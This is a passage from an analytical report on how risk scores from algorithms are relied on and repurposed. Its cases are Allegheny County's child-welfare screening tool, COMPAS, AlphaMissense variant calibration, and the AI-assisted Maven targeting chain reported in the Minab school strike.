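The county takes the study as evidence that its staff don't rely on the tool too much. But screeners who ignored the score completely would have produced the same pattern. They probably didn't ignore it, because their decisions moved closer to the model's estimates of risk after the launch. The test also came when the tool was new and many screeners distrusted it. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. People who have used a reliable tool for years might be less likely to notice a fault.

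Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners for a 2022 study, which the county's review also summarises. The screeners used the details of each report to work out what was happening in the family, and then decided whether to trust the score. But they didn't know which data the tool used or how much weight each item had, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as a collaborative "game". In a 2017 survey for the county, 89% of screeners said they understood the content of the data sources. Staff and software may have changed between the survey and the study, but people can also feel well informed about a score without knowing much about it.

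Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressured to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. That extra work makes the right to override a score less useful.

Other research suggests that scores often have little effect. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and too little to its present situation. They did not object in principle to using an algorithm, but they rarely changed a decision to match the score. For such users, ignoring a correct warning is probably a bigger problem than over-reliance.

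### Racial disparities and the ACLU's critique

Studies of the Allegheny tool seem to conflict on whether it reduces or increases racial disparities. The county says the tool has reduced them. But *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did.

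Both can be true because they compare different things. Suppose that, without a tool, staff investigate reports about Black children 10 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The gap would be 15 points if staff followed the tool automatically, and 6 points if they used it with discretion. The tool would then help staff narrow the gap, but only because they don't always follow it.

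Allegheny County's 2024 review cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. It also cites an evaluation by Stanford researchers in which the racial gap in removals disappeared.

These results are less certain than the review suggests. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises the same Stanford evaluation but marks only the change in opened cases as statistically significant, not the changes in investigations or removals. The review reprints the figures without those marks. The summary also calls the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues independent, although both colleagues, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, had helped build the tool. Their involvement makes outside confirmation more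 valuable, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado provides some confirmation. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that access to the algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, although the size of the effect was uncertain.

How a racial gap closes also matters. In an earlier evaluation of the Allegheny tool, the gap in opened cases shrank largely because the county opened more cases for white children. The additional cases may have protected some children whom screeners would otherwise have missed, but the smaller gap did not mean fewer interventions for Black families.

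The ACLU argued that the algorithm contained hidden policy decisions, which the county and its developers had made before any screener saw a score. One was to give a household the score of its highest-scoring child. Another was to use jail and juvenile probation records, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest and which a family can't change. The US Justice Department has also scrutinised the tool, after concerns that it might unfairly flag parents with disabilities.

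The county has published answers to objections like these. It leaves race out of the model, but concedes that other factors, such as criminal history, are correlated with race. It uses even unproven allegations of neglect because they help predict later removals. It also says the model does more than reproduce the agency's habits, because a judge decides each removal after hearing from lawyers for everyone involved.

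Its main argument compares the tool with what staff did before. Without the tool, they investigated 48% of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The comparison is somewhat circular because the model itself defined which reports were high-risk. But the large difference in later foster care placements suggests that the scores reflected real differences between families, even if removals are an imperfect measure of danger.

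Restricting who sees the score does not answer the ACLU's objection. If the model picks out the wrong families, the county will investigate some of them needlessly, no matter how few people see their scores. The tool was still in use in October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

### Does restricting access limit misuse?

Chicago's scores were open to every police officer and spread to prosecutors, the sheriff and the mayor's office, while Allegheny County's score seems to have stayed with its call screeners. This contrast suggests that limiting access helps confine a score to one use, but the two cases also differed in many other ways.

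| | Chicago | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision the score was for | Left largely to commanders at first, then several | Whether to investigate a report |
| Who could see it | All officers and several outside agencies | Call screeners and their supervisors |
| How current it was | Unchanged for almost two and a half years | Calculated for each new report |
| Evaluation | None of versions 2 to 5 | Several studies, some of them commissioned by the county |

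The most important difference was probably the purpose of the scores. Allegheny's screeners had to decide what to do about every call, with or without a score. Chicago's commanders received a list of names that wasn't tied to any particular decision, so they and their officers had to find a use for it.

The 2013 pilot suggests that restricting access would not have been enough in Chicago. The list had only 426 names at the time, and the department had sent it to its own commanders, yet officers apparently used it to look for suspects. Restricting access can keep a score from new readers, but the intended readers can still misuse it, so they need to know which decision it is for and which uses are forbidden.

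Supervision is also easier when fewer people use a score. In 2019 Allegheny had 23 call screener positions, few enough for managers to train everyone and review individual decisions. Even there, staff shortages in late 2017 led screeners to sort calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and managers found out only by luck. A police force with thousands of officers would be much harder to supervise.

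We also know more about what went wrong in Chicago, because an inspector general examined arrest reports and emails. The evidence that Allegheny's score has not spread beyond its intended use comes mostly from the county itself. The county may well be right, but senior police staff in Chicago also said that no outside agency could see their scores. An independently audited log of everyone who opened a score would be more convincing.

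So restricting access probably limits repurposing, but the comparison can't show by how much. The restriction also lasts only as long as managers want to keep it. In 2019 Allegheny County said its "conservative approach" had been right, but that too many high-risk families were still not getting services. It began to explore whether the managers and supervisors of investigations should see the score, and whether the score could replace a state-required risk assessment.

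Each of these ideas had a sensible reason, as repurposing often does at first. Using the score to choose closed cases for a quality review would do little harm, because the decisions would already have been made. Showing it to an investigator's supervisor would be riskier, because the investigation would no longer be independent of the score. In April 2024 the county said that investigators and caseworkers still never saw the score.

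COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its developer designed it to help prison and probation services decide on supervision and treatment, but in Wisconsin the scores also appeared in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Saunders and colleagues note researchers' warnings that such tools were meant for managing institutions' resources, not for targeting individuals. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report with the scores to carry written cautions, among them that the company kept its method secret, that the scores were based on data about groups, and that studies had raised questions about whether such tools disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk.

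A restriction on a dashboard stops working once an officer copies the score into a report, whereas a caution stays with the score when it is passed on. An agency that wants to confine a score to one use therefore has to control the copies too. It can forbid staff to write scores in case files and emails, and delete each score from the working system once the decision is made, keeping a separate record for auditors. This would have been much easier for Chicago in 2013, with 426 names, than in 2019, after four years of putting scores in arrest reports.

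## Gene-variant prediction: turning a score into graded evidence

Allegheny County limited who could see its score. Anyone can look up the scores from software that predicts whether a genetic change causes disease, but clinical geneticists have rules that limit how much a score can count toward a diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital sequences the genes of a patient with an unexplained heart condition and finds a missense variant, a change to one letter of DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The average person carries more than 9,000 of these, and most do little or no harm. The laboratory has to work out whether this one explains the illness, but often can't. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive of variants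 and their links to disease, are of uncertain significance. Doctors can't use such variants to guide treatment.

AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind released in September 2023, gives each of the 71 million possible missense variants a score from 0 to 1. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), the developers started with AlphaFold, their model for predicting protein shapes. They trained it to distinguish variants common in humans and closely related primates, which they treated as benign, from variants nobody had seen, which they treated as pathogenic (disease-causing). These labels are rough, because many unseen variants are rare but harmless. The developers then used ClinVar to rescale the raw output so that it would read like a probability.

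### Two meanings of "likely pathogenic"

The developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564, "likely benign" if it scores below 0.34, and "ambiguous" otherwise. By this standard, 32% of all possible missense variants are likely pathogenic and 57% likely benign. The developers chose the cut-offs so that about 90% of the labels would be correct for variants whose effects were already known.

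But "likely pathogenic" already had a meaning in medicine. Guidelines published by two American professional bodies in 2015 tell laboratories to assign each variant to one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. The laboratory considers the patient's symptoms, whether affected relatives carry the variant, how common the variant is, laboratory experiments and computer predictions. In a later statistical version of the guidelines, "likely pathogenic" means a probability of at least 90%. The 2015 guidelines treated computer predictions as the weakest grade of evidence, so a prediction could not justify the label by itself.

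The two 90% figures are easy to confuse. The developers' figure applies to a collection with many known disease variants. Among rare variants in general, a much smaller share cause disease, so more of the "likely pathogenic" labels would be wrong. The figure is also an average over all variants above the cut-off, and a variant that scores 0.57 gets the same label as one that scores 0.99.

When Google DeepMind launched AlphaMissense, it warned that the predictions "are not designed to be used in the clinic directly" and need to be combined with other evidence. The download page, *Predictions for AlphaMissense* (2023), adds that nobody has validated or approved the model for clinical use. But it also says readers can interpret a score as the probability that a variant is "clinically pathogenic", which weakens the warning.

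The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) has also added AlphaMissense to several of its databases and tools, and the labels now appear in DECIPHER, a platform for investigating rare diseases, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB*. Illumina's software adds such information to a patient's list of variants. In its sample output, the record has a field for the label, called "classification", but none for the warning.

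Livesey, Badonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor*, argue that DeepMind's labels could easily confuse users, including patients and their families. They recommend wording with no clinical definition, such as "possibly damaging", which the older program PolyPhen-2 uses. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, also object that DeepMind's use of "likely pathogenic" is inconsistent with the clinical term. Neither paper measures how often people have confused DeepMind's label with the clinical term.

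There is better evidence that laboratories have relied too much on developers' cut-offs in general. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) examined three older tools that laboratories often used with their default settings. SIFT flagged 50% of rare variants in the general population as damaging, PolyPhen-2 flagged 29% and CADD flagged 65%, although only about 4% are likely to cause disease. A score exactly at CADD's cut-off was evidence that a variant was harmless. Even when all three tools agreed at their default cut-offs, the result didn't reach even the weakest grade of evidence.

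### From a score to a probability

Pejaver and colleagues developed a way to work out how much a score should count. They did this for ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting genetic variants. The method uses the same odds calculation as the gun detector example:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that a variant causes disease before anyone looks at its score. The likelihood ratio is how common that score is among pathogenic variants, divided by how common it is among benign ones. The posterior odds are the odds that the variant causes disease after accounting for the score.

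The researchers compared known pathogenic variants with those in gnomAD, a database of DNA from the general population, and estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in known disease genes are pathogenic. The prior odds are therefore 0.0441 / 0.9559, or about 0.046. If a score has a likelihood ratio of 5.79, the posterior odds are 0.046 × 5.79, or about 0.267, which is a 21% probability that the variant is pathogenic.

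Pejaver and colleagues estimated the likelihood ratio for each score from 11,834 ClinVar variants whose effects were known, leaving out those they knew a tool had trained on. They moved a narrow window along the scale of scores and compared the pathogenic and benign variants inside it, so that a variant that barely passes a cut-off doesn't get credit for the much higher scores above it. They set thresholds using the cautious end of the margin of error, and nearly all the thresholds held up when they checked them on 9,114 newer variants.

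Bergquist and colleagues applied the method to AlphaMissense. The probabilities in this table assume a prior of 4.41% and are the minimum for each grade.

| AlphaMissense score | Evidence of disease | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 to 0.791 | None | 0 | – | – |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | Supporting | 1 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | Moderate | 2 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | Between moderate and strong | 3 | 13.9 | 39% |
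| 0.990 or more | Strong | 4 | 33.5 | 61% |

Scores below 0.170 are evidence that a variant is harmless and receive up to three negative points. Scores from 0.564 to 0.791 receive no points, although the developers call variants in this range "likely pathogenic".

Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so a laboratory can add up the points from different kinds of evidence instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. A variant needs six points to count as likely pathogenic, according to slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026). Six points raise a probability of 4.41% to about 90%. Even the highest AlphaMissense score gives only four points, so the laboratory would need other evidence to classify the heart patient's variant as likely pathogenic, such as affected relatives with the same variant.

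*Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a page in an EMBL-EBI training course, teaches that a score of 0.8 suggests that 8 in 10 variants with that score are likely to be pathogenic. In the table, however, 0.8 is only supporting evidence, for which the probability of pathogenicity starts at 10%.

Both figures could be right for different sets of variants. Suppose half the ClinVar variants that the developers used to rescale the scores were pathogenic, though the real share may differ. A probability of 80% in that set would mean a likelihood ratio of 4. If only 4.41% of variants are pathogenic, the same ratio gives a probability of about 16%. By the same calculation, a score of 0.564 would raise the probability from 4.41% to less than 6%.

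Some geneticists worried that the new grades would produce too much strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked this in 300 people with rare diseases and found that the median person had one variant with strong computational evidence of disease, and no one had more than four. That seems manageable for a laboratory that then looks for other evidence.

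### Why the gene matters

A single set of thresholds will be wrong for some genes. Chen and colleagues estimated the prior separately for 648 genes and got values from almost 0 to 32.2%. A likelihood ratio of 5.79 would raise a prior of 1% to about 6%, but a prior of 32.2% to about 73%. Researchers also disagree on the average prior. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, whose calibration includes AlphaMissense, assumes a prior of 10%, which the same ratio would raise to 39%.

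The likelihood ratio for a given score can also vary by gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* examined BRCA1, some variants of which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. AlphaMissense worked well in BRCA1 with cut-offs near 0.7. Variants with scores of 0.75 or more had an average likelihood ratio of about 7, which would be moderate evidence. The thresholds intended for all genes give no points to a score of 0.75.

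Chen and colleagues set separate thresholds for each of 132 genes. The benefit was large for *MSH2*, another cancer gene, with the predictor REVEL. The general thresholds assigned evidence in the right direction to 53% of the gene's variants with known effects, and its own thresholds to 93%. For AlphaMissense, separate thresholds did at least as well as the general ones in 64 of 98 genes, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

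These 132 genes are only about 3% of known disease genes, because most genes have too few variants with known effects. For 2,637 others, the researchers pooled variants from parts of different proteins where the predictor's scores followed similar patterns. This is a reasonable compromise, but it assumes that regions with similar score patterns also have similar patterns of disease.

### Testing a predictor on what it has already seen

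A calibration's reliability depends on the variants used to make it, and the predictor may have been trained on some of them. Livesey and Marsh (2025) describe two forms of this problem, which they call circularity, in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*. In the first, the same variants appear in both the training data and the test data. In the second, the variants differ but come from the same genes, so a predictor can score well just by learning that variants in a certain gene are usually pathogenic.

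AlphaMissense did not use clinical labels to learn to tell pathogenic variants from benign ones, so its risk of circularity is smaller than that of many other predictors. Some risk remains because its training treated common variants as benign, and laboratories often classify variants as benign because they are common. The later rescaling of its scores with ClinVar probably matters less, because it did not change how the variants ranked.

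One way to avoid circularity is to test predictors against laboratory experiments that measure how thousands of changes affect a protein. Livesey and Marsh did this for 97 predictors and 36 proteins, leaving out variants found in ClinVar or gnomAD. AlphaMissense was one of the most consistent performers, which suggests its good results on clinical data are not mainly due to circularity. But accuracy depended heavily on the protein. The best predictor's correlation with the experiments was close to 0.8 for some proteins and about 0.3 for others.

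Greater use of predictors could make future tests of their accuracy less reliable. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* warns that computer predictions may already have influenced some recent clinical classifications. A predictor tested against those classifications would look more accurate than it is. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record the raw score and which version of a tool a laboratory used, so that later researchers can account for this influence.

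### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding points from different kinds of evidence works only if each kind contributes something new. Laboratories can give a variant two points if it lies in a critical part of a protein or where disease variants cluster. But predictors also tend to give high scores to variants in these places, partly because those parts have stayed unchanged through evolution.

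Suppose a variant gets four points for a score of 0.99 and two more for its location. With six points, it is likely pathogenic, with a probability of about 90%. If the score already captured the evidence from the location, the variant should have only four points and a probability of about 61%, which leaves it in the uncertain class. Counting that evidence twice would give doctors a result they might act on when it should have been inconclusive.

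Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of four points for a prediction and a location combined. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of a heart rhythm disorder, tested the effect of this limit with REVEL and AlphaMissense. The limit is fairly crude, since the location sometimes adds real information, and Pejaver and colleagues say more research is needed to set it properly.

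A laboratory could also count rarity twice, because it can give points to a variant for being absent from the general population, and AlphaMissense learned to treat unseen variants as pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues allow laboratories to combine rarity with predictions from tools that don't use a variant's frequency directly. Bergquist and colleagues excluded tools that rely strongly on frequency from their calibration but included AlphaMissense, so they apparently considered the overlap small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

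Using several predictors can cause the same error. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* points out that predictors built on shared data may agree without providing independent evidence. ClinGen recommends choosing one tool before looking at any scores, which also stops staff from trying several and reporting the highest score.

The guidelines are being revised, and Laner (2026) lists avoiding double counting among the goals of version 4. In their poster *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories try a draft on 30 variants. One missense variant, described as "Predict data only", was meant to get eight points, and all 25 classifications rated it likely pathogenic. The poster doesn't explain the description. If it means that computer predictions supplied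 all eight points, the draft gives them far more weight than the current rules do, and double counting would cause more serious errors. ClinGen marks its calculator for the draft as not intended for clinical use.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold's predicted structures come with a different score that users can misread, called pLDDT. It estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how accurately AlphaFold has predicted the local structure around each amino acid. EMBL-EBI's AlphaFold Database lets users colour the same structure by pLDDT or by average AlphaMissense score, which makes the two easy to mix up. A pLDDT of 95 means that the local structure is probably right, not that changing that amino acid would cause disease.

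Low scores are harder to interpret. A region with a pLDDT below 50 often has no fixed shape, or takes one only when it binds to another molecule. The picture often shows it as a long, loose strand, which users might mistake for the protein's real shape or for a software failure. Variants in such a region can still cause disease, so a low pLDDT is not a reason to dismiss a variant.

A high score on every amino acid doesn't guarantee that the whole structure is right, because AlphaFold may predict two parts of a protein well but place them wrongly relative to each other. A separate measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how reliable their relative position is.

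AlphaFold's file format can also mislead, because it stores pLDDT in the field that experimental structures use for the B-factor. A high B-factor usually means that an atom's position is less certain, so a program that colours structures by this field without checking the file's source can make the most reliable parts look the least reliable.

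## Intelligence and targeting: outputs passed along a chain of analysts

Intelligence agencies, like genetics laboratories, have formal rules for weighing evidence. But an intelligence judgement may pass through several organisations before anyone acts on it, and the people who finally do may see very little of what the first analyst knew. The reviewers' doubts about the Kenwood gun alert were lost within twenty minutes, and a military target can stay on file for more than ten years, which leaves far more time for doubts to be lost.

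### The questions in the agencies' framework

The U.S. Intelligence Community's AI ethics framework, first published as version 1.0 in June 2020, consists mostly of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. It is explicitly "not a checklist", so an agency can skip questions that don't apply, and it has no pass mark. Besides asking what a system is not for and who can stop it, the framework has several questions about what happens to a result after it leaves the system:

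- How do outputs show that they came from an AI?
- How would an analyst answer a reader who asks, "How do you know this?"
- How did the agency independently verify the results?
- Could putting an accountable human in the process introduce confirmation bias?

A good answer to "How do you know this?" would describe the data and tools behind the output and how the agency assessed their accuracy, rather than just say that the software flagged it.

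The question about confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs) is more surprising, because naming an accountable person is normally a safeguard. But a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may look mainly for signs that it is right, and one who has already approved a result has a reason to defend it. The framework offers no solution, but one possibility is to have reviewers judge the raw evidence before they see the machine's label.

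The framework also refers to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for the agencies' analysis. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it is still current, and separate evidence from assumptions. They must also distinguish likelihood from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is, so an analyst can think something likely but have low confidence in that judgement. A software score of 0.9 on its own doesn't make this distinction or show whether the underlying picture is from last week or from 2013.

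In November 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community's website listed the document as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework", using the Trump administration's new name for AI. The agencies' ethics principles and their guidance on buying AI models have similar new titles, so the new name seems to reflect a change in terminology across the whole collection. The questions above come from version 1.0.

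### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, initially to have software find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over.

One early case shows how even a correct detection can mislead. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) recounts that the survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that was not evidence of who was inside.

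Palantir's current product, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data on one screen. It can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend weapons, reducing hours or days of planning to minutes (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

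### How a record becomes a target

For a building, the process starts long before anyone opens Maven. The steps are roughly these, according to Albergotti and to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times:

1. An analyst studies images and other intelligence and decides what the building is.
2. Somebody enters that judgement in the official target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.
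3. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, adds the building to a list of possible targets, which military lawyers examine.
4. Planners use Maven to compare and rank targets.
5. Reviewers check the targets again a day or two before the strike, and a commander decides.

The age of the evidence can go unrecorded at the second step. An analyst might think, "This probably belongs to the naval base, judging by a picture from 2013," but enter only a category and a location. A recommendation that Maven produces from this entry in 2026 will look new. People further along may also see that others approved the target but not how sure the first analyst was.

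Records also become less reliable as they age if nobody updates them. Suppose one listed building in 200 changes to civilian use each year. Out of 1,000 records, about 5 would be wrong after one year and about 49 after ten. By then, a confidence level that was justified when the analyst wrote it would be too high.

### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. The mission concluded that the US had hit the school with two cruise missiles in an airstrike, and found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime.

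The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. The school also had its own website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard. Video and missile fragments pointed to American Tomahawk missiles, according to Just Security.

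Outsiders can check most of this evidence, but explanations of the mistake rely mainly on anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated data might have caused the mistake. People briefed on the inquiry said Central Command had set the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB.

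The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. Sources told CNN that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Washington Post reported that the building's category was "factory", according to Newser, but Bloomberg's sources said military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

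### What part the AI played

Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a target list for years. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said Maven had played a larger part. They said it had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

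These accounts are compatible. People apparently made the original mistake about the building and failed to correct it, and Maven may then have passed it on in a form that looked more current and authoritative. None of these reports describes software mistaking the school for a base in an image. Without Maven, planners using the same database might still have chosen the same building by hand.

Reports also conflict about Claude's role. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing targets. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played. He added that a human makes the final decision. David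 Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab, but EconoTimes notes that this was only his own assessment.

The Pentagon has published very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack but stopped short of admitting responsibility. Officials also stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, and one asked again in October. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

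### Putting the framework's questions to the chain

The framework is for intelligence agencies, which include the DIA but not Central Command, a military command. Its main example of a serious consequence is also an action that could deprive people of constitutional rights, which fits surveillance of Americans better than an airstrike abroad. Its questions are still useful for testing the reported chain.

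| Question | Reported situation at Minab | Would an honest answer have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| "How do you know this?" | The target came from an outdated database entry | Probably, if the answer included when someone last judged what the building was |
| How did someone independently verify the result? | Several reviews, but no correction | Yes, if the answer had to include a check against new evidence |
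| How complete are the data the AI relies on? | At least two intelligence databases had no link to MIDB | It would have exposed the weakness, but not this particular school |
| Who can act on a concern? | The 2019 note never reached commanders | Yes, if someone had followed up the note |
| Could the human reviewer introduce confirmation bias? | Some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much | Only if the answer led to a different kind of review |
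| How do outputs show that they came from an AI? | Not reported | Probably not, because the error was in a record made by people |

The question about marking AI outputs helps least here. An "AI-generated" label might have made someone doubt Maven's ranking, but it wouldn't have given them a reason to doubt that the building was military.

Independent verification would probably have helped most. As with face matches, a check is independent only if it would probably have come out differently had there been a mistake. Rereading the database entry doesn't meet that standard, however many people do it, but comparing old and new satellite pictures or searching the internet does. Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings.

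Maven's recommendation also fails the test if the software took the building's category from the same database. A reviewer who treated the database entry and the recommendation as two reasons to strike would be counting the same evidence twice, a mistake geneticists can also make with a variant's location and its computer score.

Target vetting, the process in US targeting rules for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the school.

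### Dates and sources that stay attached

The obvious remedy, a date that stays on every target record as software or staff pass it on, could have made things worse if each record carried only one date. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would put it in 2019, at least three years after the wall appeared. If so, even the old pictures should have shown a separate site. The more likely problem is that nobody used them to reconsider an even older judgement. A "last reviewed" date could have been more recent than the imagery and given even more false reassurance.

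A label therefore needs at least the date of the newest image and the date when someone last used evidence to decide what the building was. It should also give the source and the analyst's confidence, as Directive 203 requires in written analysis. Maven could then show that a recommendation made today depends on a judgement more than ten years old.

Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt extra checks, so the use of old data, if confirmed, could have been prevented. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell military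 from civilian buildings. Either the earlier safeguards were inadequate, or staff had not set them up or used them properly.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". This would explain why the features arrived only after a disaster that a date check could have helped prevent.

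A warning is also easy to ignore when hundreds of old records have one. It would be safer for Maven to withhold a building from the list of recommendations until someone has compared a recent image with an older one. But Maven can't correct the official databases, so a correction could still get lost, as the 2019 note did, unless a person enters it there.

The reviewer should also look for something different from what the planners looked for. Civilian-harm specialists would have first asked who might be inside the building, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the school, and linked their absence to staff cuts. TribLive also describes cuts to civilian-protection staff at Central Command and at a Pentagon centre that Congress wrote into law in 2022. If too few specialists remain to examine every site, they could start with old records of buildings in residential areas.

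### Does speed leave time for review?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Critics worry that at this pace human review becomes a formality. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate, and that "mistakes will be made".

If a careful check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for about 42 people. If each check takes two minutes, three people can do it in one shift. In both cases, the military could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every target.

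The military replies that speed is an advantage in itself. Cooper said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", while commanders still decide what to strike. Speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites a general who credited AI with warning aircrews of threats in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A high rate of strikes doesn't by itself prove that reviews were hasty, because staff can examine fixed targets long before a war.

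This defence is strong for missile warnings and moving targets, where a delay can lead to deaths, but much weaker for a building that has stood for years, when planners can obtain a new picture before the campaign begins.

The number of targets may have contributed to the error at Minab. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, which would have left reviewers less time for each one. Faster software can make this worse if it lengthens the list and the number of reviewers stays the same. The case is not clear evidence that speed caused the error, because analysts had seven years to act on the 2019 note.

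A daily cap on the number of fixed targets added to the final list could address this. The cap would be based on the number of reviewers and a minimum time for each check. Warnings to aircrews and urgent moving targets would be exempt. The cap would delay some legitimate strikes, and commanders under pressure could classify more targets as urgent. Supervisors could test the reviews by adding known schools and clinics to practice lists and counting how many the reviewers caught.

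There is little evidence so far that AI targeting reduces civilian harm overall. Shabibi's analysis of US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, found no sign of such a reduction, and civilian harm increased. But the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the increase can't be attributed to Maven. For Minab, the Pentagon could most usefully publish how long each reviewer spent on the site, which images and dates they saw, and whether anyone would have chosen the site that day without Maven's recommendation.

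## Language models: fluent text taken for checked findings

Text from a language model can look checked when nobody has checked it, just as Maven's recommendations looked new even when they rested on old judgements. Readers usually take a footnote, a quotation or an exact figure as a sign that the writer looked it up. A lawyer who gave a case's name, court, year and page number had normally looked up the case.

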